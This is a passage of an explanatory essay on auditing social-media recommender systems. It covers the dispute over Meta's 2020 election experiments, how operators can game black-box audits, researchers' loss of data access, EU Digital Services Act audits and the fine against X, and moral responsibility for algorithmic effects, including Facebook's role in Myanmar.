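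How researchers group posts can matter as much as the baseline. González-Bailón and colleagues studied the news links that American Facebook users shared and saw during the 2020 election, and concluded that Facebook's ranking increased ideological segregation, the tendency of liberals and conservatives to see different news. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to the journal *Science*, replied that the evidence suggested no overall increase. The original study had grouped the links in more than one way, including by website. If liberals and conservatives share different articles from the same newspaper, their news looks identical when grouped by website but completely separate when grouped by article.

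### Separating the ranker from the user

A person's feed depends on the algorithm, the person's own history and the data from everyone else, and the feed alone doesn't show how much each contributed. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when Instagram suggests videos on other subjects. An auditor who measured the variety of this user's feed would find very little and might blame the algorithm.

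One remedy is to change an input, such as a user's history or other people's data, and see how the recommendations change. An item is "reachable" if some permitted change to a user's history would lead the system to recommend it. A job seeker who repeatedly changes her searches and profile but never sees jobs in a new field has a reachability problem. Recommendations are "stable" if they change little when other people's data change.

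Outsiders can test reachability, at least roughly, by giving staged accounts different histories. The counterfactual bots on YouTube worked much this way. Only the operator can test stability, because that requires retraining the system on altered data.

Audits that use test accounts cover few of the people who use a service. If an auditor describes users by ten interests, each present or absent, covering every combination takes 1,024 accounts, and adding age, location or whom they follow takes more. The choice of accounts can change the finding, as it did for election rumours in Duskin and colleagues' midterm audit.

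### The dispute over the 2020 Facebook experiment

Operators also change their rankers, sometimes before researchers have published. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram because both services are now so different. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 in response to TikTok. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines a later shift on Facebook. Researchers have a worse problem when the ranker changes during a study, as it did in 2020.

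In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported an experiment that moved some users to a chronological feed. It covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The switch had no measurable effect on political attitudes, but it changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy material was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the ranking algorithm appeared to protect users against misinformation.

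Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the ranked feed Guess and colleagues studied was not Facebook's usual one. Around the election, Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed to make unreliable news less visible, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

The public has details of only twelve of these changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One type reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the estimated probability that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 70% likely to break the rules lost 70% of its distribution. Facebook withdrew these demotions in early December and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. It withdrew a similar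 measure against claims of voter fraud on 30 November. The experiment's comparison group therefore used several versions of the ranker over three months.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate dataset from Meta on how often users viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The researchers concluded that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

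A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the changes cut the ranked share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76). If they applied only from 3 November, for 50 of the study's 90 days, it would have been about 68. In either case, the ordinary ranker would still have shown less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed, but by 22% or 32% instead of 41%.

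The true figure could lie outside that range. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while they say the original study counted posts from users with two or more reports. They also acknowledge that the dates of the emergency changes and the experiment don't match exactly, and that a surge in election falsehoods could have affected their estimate.

The original authors replied in *Science* that their conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they agreed readers should not apply the results to other versions of the algorithm. They pointed out that the paper compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that they had warned a different ranking system might give different results. That warning was general, however, and *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later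 critique of research run with platforms, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

It is less clear who knew about the measures. Meta told the journal that it had been open about them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Alongside the exchange, the journal published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Thorp, the editor-in-chief, said that the paper needed no correction but that people citing it before the 2024 election should know of the concerns, according to a newspaper report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

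The reply reasonably defends the experiment, but not broad claims based on it. Guess and colleagues measured what happened when people left the ranker that Facebook was running that autumn, so they could not show that Facebook's ordinary ranker protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the ordinary ranker changes anyone's politics either, because their data covered only news viewing.

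The project's safeguards included an ethics review, preregistered hypotheses and an archive of data for other researchers, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). Preregistration stops researchers from hiding unwelcome results, but Facebook did not have to register changes to the feed. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, though it had no right to approve the paper before publication. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission". Jackson reports that Meta did not set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election.

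### Everyone else's feed

Interference between users limits researchers' experiments, just as it limits A/B tests. Suppose a ranker makes each person one point colder towards the other party by choosing what that person sees, and another four points colder by changing what everyone else posts. An experiment that turns the ranker off for 1% of users will find a difference of one point, but turning it off for everyone would make a difference of five.

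*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares such an experiment to a test of whether high demand causes blackouts. If engineers raise the load on a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it on many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. In both cases the two groups look the same, so an engineer who relied on the comparison would conclude that high demand is harmless.

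In another of the 2020 experiments, Meta reduced how much some Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources and found no fall in polarisation. But these users' friends kept the normal ranking, which influenced what the friends read and passed on. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that avoiding this problem would require putting each person in the same group as all their friends and family on social media, and they know of no experiment that has done so.

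Studying larger groups would help, but researchers would still have no society without the algorithm for comparison. Nobody knows how politics would have developed without Facebook or Twitter. Experiments in which people quit these platforms are a poor substitute, because the effects of years of use may last longer than the experiment.

The closest researchers can get to observing a society without social media is to compare places that got internet access or social media at different times. These studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, lower trust and more support for populists. They assume that the timing affected politics only through social media, which is hard to defend because the internet changed so much else. The comparison also becomes impossible once everyone is online.

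For these reasons, an experiment that finds no effect does not prove that a feed is harmless to society. But the same arguments are not evidence of harm, and they also apply to experiments that do find effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that even the direction of a result can be misleading. They would prefer researchers to test particular changes to ranking, on whole groups of connected people where possible, and to use models to link the results to long-term trends. Operators and regulators would then at least know what to change.

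### When the operator knows about the audit

An operator that knows what an auditor will measure can improve the result without improving the feed. Bagchi and colleagues warn that companies could change their algorithms during a study to look better. There is no evidence that Meta had this motive in 2020, when it had an obvious public reason to act.

In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had studied which search terms people in Japan used to find scam ads in its public Ad Library. Staff ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. This also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram, so users benefited. But anyone who judged the platforms by those searches, as a regulator might, would have underestimated the remaining problem.

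Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse the same weakness in audits of recommenders. Suppose an auditor's software scores a harmful video 0.9 out of 1 with one caption and 0.1 with another. The operator could cut the measured harm by almost 90% by switching captions, even though people would still watch the same video. Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of an item the highest score that any version gets. They tested this only on artificial data, and it works only if the auditor correctly identifies which versions are equivalent.

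### A mathematical limit

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on black-box audits, in which the auditor can query a system but can't look inside it. Suppose a system decides whether to show a job ad to each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. An auditor tests it on 100 of the men and 100 of the women and finds that it would show the ad to 50 of each, so the system looks fair.

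The operator then changes the system but keeps those 200 answers the same, in case the auditor checks them again. The changed system shows the ad to all 900 other men and none of the other women, so 95% of men and 5% of women now see it.

Choosing the 200 people more cleverly would not have helped. If the system is flexible enough to give any pattern of answers, the auditor learns nothing about the people they didn't ask about. Godinot and colleagues prove that no strategy for choosing questions then beats picking people at random. The auditor can only ask more questions, and even with 900 people of each sex and the same even split, the operator could still create a gap of 10 percentage points.

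Systems that follow a simple rule are easier to audit than flexible ones. If an auditor knows that a system shows an ad to every man above some age, they can line up 1,000 men by age and find the cut-off by checking whether ten well-chosen men are shown the ad. Modern machine-learned models are much closer to the flexible kind.

The theorem covers systems that give yes-or-no answers about two groups, and a feed is more complicated. Some of its assumptions also favour the auditor, who knows what type of model the operator uses and receives honest answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers an operator that falsifies its answers, and finds that a few false answers can hide unfairness, especially towards a small group. In a group of 50, ten false answers move the result by 20 percentage points.

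The theorem, however, concerns a single audit meant to guarantee later behaviour. An auditor who returned with a fresh random sample would have a good chance of catching the switch in the example. Audits also work better when the operator can't predict the test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that an operator who knows what the auditor expects of an honest system can always pick a model that looks both honest and fair, if such a model exists. This supports the European Commission's decision to keep its TikTok tests secret.

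### Lost access

Bagchi and colleagues could check the 2020 experiment only because Meta had given researchers the data on news links. They report that Facebook has not updated this dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat the check for the 2024 election.

Other sources have closed altogether. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. CrowdTangle showed how much engagement a post received but not how many people saw it, so it could never measure amplification directly. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, includes view counts, but researchers have to apply for access and most news organisations do not qualify.

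In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data, which had let approved academics collect up to 10 million tweets a month. The new packages for large-scale use reportedly started at 42,000 dollars a month, far beyond most research budgets.

Researchers who collect data without permission risk legal action. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform, accusing it of collecting data unlawfully and driving away advertisers. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A university team may not be able to afford to defend such a case, even if it would win.

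Companies also have a legitimate reason to restrict access, which is to protect users' privacy. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a major Facebook privacy scandal, got its data through an academic's app. Facebook cited privacy in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension recorded the political ads that volunteers saw. It said a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The commission's acting head of consumer protection told Facebook in a letter that the order allowed it to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

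## Do published code, required audits and data access laws help?

Companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like, so the European Union has made some access compulsory. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo a yearly independent audit and to give researchers data. X has also voluntarily published much of its recommender's code.

Published code mainly shows what a company designed. Unintended behaviour comes mostly from trained models and from how people react to them, and outsiders still see little of either.

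### What Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released code for selecting, ranking and filtering posts, but not the trained models or the data behind them. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that releasing those would violate users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside Twitter could run the ranker to find out why it had recommended a particular tweet. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) also found that outsiders could not replicate the neural network at the centre of the system, so it measured amplification from public view counts instead.

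Twitter stored the engagement weights outside the code because it adjusted them often, and it published them in a separate file. It also left out the training code for most of the models that detect rule-breaking tweets, because it feared that people would game them. Those models can quietly demote a post, so an outsider trying to explain a post's low reach couldn't rule out that one of them had demoted it.

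The weights were still useful to researchers. Epstein and colleagues used the high weight for replies to explain why X's feed might go against users' values. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* rebuilt the 2023 ranker from the released code, which makes it possible to change the weights and see which posts rise. The study also tried the weights X adopted in 2026. But the researchers did not have Twitter's trained model, so their version shows how a ranker of this design tends to behave and only approximates how Twitter's behaved.

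Code is also easy to misread. Twitter's code contained labels such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican", which alarmed many readers. Anil Dash, the head of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the truth was probably boring. But Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI says that earlier versions of the code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The evidence for that is weak if the labels were for testing and monitoring, as Efstratiou and colleagues think. Monitoring could still benefit Musk if engineers rejected any change that lowered his numbers, and the code would contain no trace of that decision.

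### What X published in 2026

PPC Land reported that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements, and to publish it again every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January. The notes in X's repository list no update before 15 May.

The January code did not appear to include the weights, which X published in August. The May release added a trained model that anyone can download and run. X calls it a "mini" version, and it has only two layers. Researchers can use it to see how the parts of the system fit together, but they can't assume it ranks posts the way the full model does.

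X's switch to a Grok-based ranker has made the model's absence from the published code more important, because the model now handles ranking decisions that written rules used to handle. If the model predicts that a user has a 4% chance of liking a political post and a 1% chance of replying, the post scores 0.07 under the August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. A second model, trained on more argumentative users, might predict the same chance of a like but a 2% chance of a reply, which would raise the score to 0.12 without any change to the published code.

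Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to favour the right, since a model trained on engagement will learn that anger gets reactions. This is plausible, but readers cannot confirm it from the published code, because any such preference would be inside the model.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* measured how much outsiders can learn from the older repository, which X updated in 2025 and which has about 615,000 lines of code. The researchers started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, until they reached something X had not released. They sorted the components into four levels:

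| What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| The rule, but not necessarily the numbers in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the user does not follow, set at 0.75 by default |
| That the system calls on another service, but not how that service works | Grok's annotations of posts |
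| Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content |

The components that rank and filter posts were in the last two rows. The researchers found 13 places where working code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. They also found 36 references to settings in 2023 code that the system no longer uses, which a careless reader would have counted as further gaps. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

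Outsiders can still use published code to foresee some unintended effects, such as posts written to draw replies. They might also spot ordinary programming faults, like the one X fixed in July 2026, if the faulty code is in the part X publishes. But they have to observe the ranker's behaviour to test whether it favours a political party or keeps showing sad videos to sad people.

### What the auditors check

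Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the firm can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't.

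*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It looks at how the auditors checked rules on explaining recommendations, offering a feed without profiling and restricting targeted advertising. The auditors' methods differed greatly between platforms and lacked technical depth.

The firms followed a general assurance standard that draws on financial auditing. Auditors using it inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers, get confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods suit accounting, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but they work less well for a recommender, which changes every time the company retrains it or adjusts a weight.

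An audit that only checks whether a procedure exists can also miss that its output is false. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, 34% of videos came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would miss this problem, though they would notice it within minutes of opening a test account.

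### The charge of audit-washing

Before the first DSA audits, Meßmer and Degeling warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) that platforms might use the audits to legitimise their practices and avoid responsibility, which they called "audit-washing". They wanted auditors to test specific scenarios. For example, an auditor could ask whether a feed shows too much self-harm material to a young adult in a personal crisis, then choose several ways to measure this. Such a test could find behaviour that nobody at the company intended or knew about.

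Critics say the required audits have fallen short. According to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, auditors have mostly checked procedures. They add that X received the only critical report in the first round and then switched to another auditor. Companies change auditors for many reasons, including price, but the switch may discourage firms that hope to be rehired from writing critical reports.

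Regulators can still act against a platform that has been audited. The table of contents of the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) shows that X cited its independent audit's conclusions to defend its advertising archive, but the Commission still found a breach.

The auditors can also reasonably argue that the law gives them little to test against. The DSA sets no threshold for evidence, and the Commission's rules require only that it be relevant, sufficient and reliable. Nobody has defined how many sad videos in a row are too many, so an auditor who failed TikTok for showing 50 would have to set the limit themselves. Solarova and colleagues accept that rigid standards might not suit such different platforms. This defence is a good answer to the accusation of bad faith, but it also implies that the audits can miss harmful behaviour.

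Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users with staged accounts and record what the system shows each one. Auditors could learn more from this method than academics can, because the DSA entitles auditors to all the relevant data. If a staged account received a harmful run of videos, they could check the platform's records to see how many real users received something similar.

### The fine against X

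Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. Under paragraph 12, they apply to the platform for public data. Under paragraph 4, they apply to a national regulator for non-public data, and the regulator vets them and sends the request to the platform.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, in its first decision that a platform had broken the law. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the evidence for each breach.

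The first breach concerned the blue checkmark. Twitter had given it to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but X sold it to anonymous subscribers, and its staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. X also ranked subscribers' replies higher, with a larger boost for more expensive subscriptions. The Commission concluded that this let people "pay for reach" while the badge made them look authoritative. The boost was intentional, and Twitter had advertised it in 2023, so people could discover it without access to the ranker.

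The second was the archive of advertisements that the DSA requires. Users could search only for one advertiser in one country over a set period, and could not search by what an ad said. Each report, even an empty one, took 3 minutes and 20 seconds because the search tool made the browser check for updates 100 times, at two seconds a check. Looking up 100 advertisers would take about five and a half hours. When French researchers looked for the ads that a sample of users had seen, only 58% were in the archive.

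The third breach concerned researchers' access to public data, and accounted for €40 million of the fine. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. It rejected some researchers only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it. Researchers who were approved could collect a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme allowed. X's terms also banned scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages), which the Commission considers necessary for research into X's recommender.

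The Commission addressed the decision to X's European company, its two parent companies and Elon Musk personally, and called them collectively "the provider of X". It borrowed the reasoning from EU competition law, which presumes that a company controls any subsidiary it wholly owns. Musk is the majority shareholder at the top of the ownership chain. As Fabbri describes it, the Commission's argument depends on his control of the companies, not on any instruction he gave about checkmarks or data.

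Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the decision a pretext for censorship. *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (Jackson and Szóka, 2026) disputes that reading. None of the three breaches was a failure to remove posts. The committee released the full text in January 2026, months before the Commission published it, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. The Commission usually keeps such evidence confidential, even though this case was about transparency.

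None of the breaches concerned anything X's ranker had learned, either. The Commission said it could rely partly on its own evidence because the breaches were "self-explanatory". Fabbri suggests that harder cases, such as proving that TikTok's feed is addictive, may need other tools. The Commission used internal documents in its later case against TikTok. A separate case covers X's recommender, which the Commission opened in December 2023 and extended in January 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

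### What X has promised

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the second and third breaches. Under the plan, which the Commission describes in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve searches of its advertising archive and let other software query it. Eligible researchers will get public data free of charge after a faster review, and X's terms will no longer forbid them to scrape it. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit of them.

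The European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit provisions. The Commission accepted the plan and clarified several points for X to consider.

Bekavac and Palmieri see two weaknesses. X promises access to "appropriate volumes" of data without saying how much that is, and it can still block scrapers by technical means after dropping the ban on scraping.

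### What researchers get once they have access

Meta and TikTok already run data services for researchers, and these show why the amount of data they provide matters. Bekavac and Palmieri used staged accounts to record everything that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent the accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They then requested the same posts through the companies' research services.

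On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts were unavailable because the accounts that published them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts, and some of the posts that became unavailable had been viewed millions of times. A researcher who used TikTok's service a month after an election would therefore underestimate how much rule-breaking material its recommender had spread.

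The services also left out most of the information attached to each post. TikTok's service supplied 32 of the 186 fields that TikTok sends to a web browser, and Instagram's supplied 100 of 236. The missing fields included moderation labels and markers for demoted posts. If a party's posts suddenly reach fewer people, those markers could show whether the company demoted the posts or users lost interest.

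Bekavac and Palmieri found these gaps only because they had scraped the feeds themselves. A company can approve every application within days and still supply data that researchers can't use to answer their question. Bekavac and Palmieri therefore want the audit of X to compare what researchers receive with what users see.

Non-public data could reveal much more. A delegated act in force since October 2025 sets out the detailed rules for requesting it, and gives the results of A/B tests as one example of what researchers might ask for. Such results could show what a change to the ranking caused and what the company knew about it. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to make these requests for only about a year, and the clearest results so far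 concern public data. Requests must also relate to risks in the EU, which may rule out asking for the results of TikTok's test on 15 million Americans.

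## Who is morally responsible for an effect nobody specified?

Internal test results could show what an operator knew about an effect and when. Whether anyone is to blame also depends on what makes a person responsible. One well-known argument is that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows:

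1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets these conditions. The operator is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
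4. Nobody else can either, so nobody is responsible for the result.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it went into service, so nobody could have predicted the delay.

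When an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias expects learning machines to cause more and more accidents of this kind. He thinks that giving up the machines is unrealistic and that morality and law will therefore have to adapt.

### Does the argument apply to feeds?

Matthias's claim about prediction fits lifts better than feeds. He is concerned with whether a particular lift will work, and he dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will. But complaints about feeds are mostly about patterns, such as angry posts getting more reach than they would in a chronological feed. Engineers can measure whether angry posts get extra reach, even though they can't predict which ones a given user will see on a given day.

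A feed's operator also has far more control than a manufacturer who sells a lift and may never see it again. The operator chose the objective, deployed the system, records what it shows and can switch it off. It can also make smaller changes, as Facebook did when it cut the points for an angry reaction to zero.

This control has limits. Engineers may not know which change would remove a pattern without creating another, and people used Facebook less wherever the company turned ranking off. Matthias would add that we need learning machines. That is persuasive for another of his examples, software that detects lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, but less so for a feed, which can be shown in chronological order instead.

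Matthias's principle about knowledge and control is also too strict if it applies only to the moment when harm occurs. A driver who falls asleep controls nothing when the car crashes, but we blame her for setting out exhausted. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. For a feed, that choice is the decision to deploy it with a particular objective. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts like the one in his example without a proper warning.

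Responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice only if someone could have foreseen the risk at the time. This leaves a gap in responsibility for new kinds of effect that no reasonable check would have found. The gap lasts only until somebody finds the effect or a competent operator would have found it.

### Many hands

Even if the operator is responsible, it consists of many people, each of whom can blame the others. Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" in 1980 in connection with public officials, and Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) applied it to computing. She also described how developers excuse themselves by treating bugs as unavoidable or blaming the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to these barriers to accountability in machine learning,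 where both excuses are easier to make because nobody wrote the rule that caused the unwanted effect.

For a feed, control and knowledge are typically divided like this:

| | What they control | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The model, its data and the details of a change | What the tests measured |
| Product manager | A team's targets and which changes it proposes to launch | Effects on usage, and complaints that reach the team |
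| Executive | The objective, the budget and how much usage to give up for safety | Summaries of internal research |
| Controlling owner | Who runs the company and what it is for | Whatever they ask to know |
| Advertiser | Where its money goes | How its own ads perform |
| Creator | What to post | Which of their own posts do well |
| User | Whom to follow and what to react to | Their own feed, but not what else it could have shown |

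Suppose ten teams each launch a change that raises the reach of hostile posts by 2%. Each team's test shows a tiny side effect or none, but together the changes raise the reach by 22%. No team chose that increase. An executive could have discovered it by keeping some users on the old system and comparing the two groups, so the people with the authority to order such a comparison are mainly responsible for the failure to check.

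A person's responsibility for an effect does not shrink because others share it. If two people push a car off a cliff, neither is only half to blame. A political party that posts vicious attacks because they get engagement is fully responsible for writing them, and the company that rewarded them is responsible too. An engineer who reports a problem and is overruled has usually done what she could, and the manager who overruled her has taken on more of the responsibility. Users who reply angrily to an insult help spread it, but few of them know that.

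### Blame, repair and the duty to look

*The Problem of Many Hands*, an online introduction, distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking accountability. For feeds, it helps to separate blame, a duty to repair and a duty to look. Blame is a judgement about past conduct. A duty to repair is an obligation to put things right, which someone can have without being to blame, like a careful person who slips on ice and breaks a neighbour's window. A duty to look is an obligation to find out what a system is doing before it hurts anyone, or at least anyone else.

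An operator that designs a behaviour is responsible for that choice and for the effects the operator expected, but this doesn't make the choice wrong. Twitter deliberately boosted paying subscribers, so people can argue about whether the boost was fair without asking who caused it.

If the operator neither intended nor knew about the behaviour, it may deserve no blame for the effect. It still has a duty to repair, since it runs the system, profits from it and is often the only party able to change it. It may also deserve blame for not looking for such effects. In July 2026, for example, X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with strangers' posts. Whether X deserves blame for not finding it earlier depends on how long a reasonable company would have taken to notice.

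If the effect was foreseeable, ignorance is a much weaker excuse. How much the operator should have checked depends on how bad the effect could be and how easy it was to check. A company that rewards clicks can be forgiven for some silly thumbnails, but it should check much more carefully if its product is spreading in a country on the edge of ethnic violence.

An operator that knows about an effect and keeps it can no longer plead ignorance and has to justify its decision. It may be able to, since removing the effect might cause something worse, and many philosophers think it is less bad to accept a harmful side effect than to aim at one, if the reason is good enough. Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that users considered "bad for the world" because the demotion led people to open the app less often. That could be a good reason only if the lost visits were valuable to users, not just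 to Facebook.

If companies were to blame only for effects they knew about, their safest policy would be never to study their own feeds. Facebook looks worse than some rivals partly because its staff did the research and somebody leaked it. A duty to look for such effects removes the advantage of not knowing, because a company is then to blame for choosing not to look.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, nationalist monks, the army and many ordinary users had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook.

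In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar told the Human Rights Council that the army was the main perpetrator of the crimes. It called the role of social media "significant", described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not decide how far posts had led to violence, but called for an independent examination of the question. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, referring to social media's "determining role", according to Time. The mission did not assess Facebook's ranking algorithm, and one of its members, Chris Sidoti, later said that it had no information about how the company's algorithms worked.

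Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit organisation that advises companies on human rights, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that people were using Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It dealt largely with removing posts that broke the rules, and advised Facebook to research how hate speech was distributed in Myanmar. This advice was sensible but left the algorithm's role unresolved.

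Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reached a much stronger conclusion. It said that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" content that incited violence, and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses. Its evidence on the algorithms comes from interviews and leaked company documents:

- In 2014 Facebook released stickers that users could put on hateful posts to promote peace. Activists noticed that the algorithm seemed to count the stickers as engagement and show the posts to more people.
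- In 2016 Facebook's researchers found that its recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all the times people joined extremist groups. The presentation dealt with German political groups.
- In 2020 staff found that more than 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya monk, came from Facebook automatically playing it after other videos. Facebook had supposedly banned him in 2018.

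Nobody wanted the effect the stickers had, though anyone who knew that the ranking formula rewarded reactions could have predicted it. The Wirathu video is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half the time people in Myanmar spent on Facebook videos went to automatically played ones, so a high figure for this video was partly normal. It also circulated three years after the massacres. None of this evidence measures how much anti-Rohingya material a chronological feed would have shown in 2017. Amnesty International makes a good case that the algorithm amplified hatred, but not that it caused any particular share of the violence.

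Many people outside the company also contributed. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), a UN analysis by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. It found that the army was behind dozens of apparently unrelated pages, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Other publishers just wanted money. Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which reached Myanmar in 2016, paid publishers according to clicks and views. Legitimate media accounted for six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar in 2015, and none of the top ten by 2018. Some of the clickbait sites spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques, though their owners did not necessarily care about the politics.

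In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Facebook's response to BSR, Warofka (2018) accepted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. He wrote that Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages, and stressed BSR's view that Facebook alone could not bring about the changes Myanmar needed. He described others abusing the platform and did not discuss whether ranking had made things worse. But he also announced that Facebook would reduce the distribution of some violent and sensational posts, which it could do only because it controlled their distribution.

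When Amnesty International asked what Meta had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta said it could not provide information about that period because of litigation. It also did not answer a question about when it first knew of the risks from its ranking.

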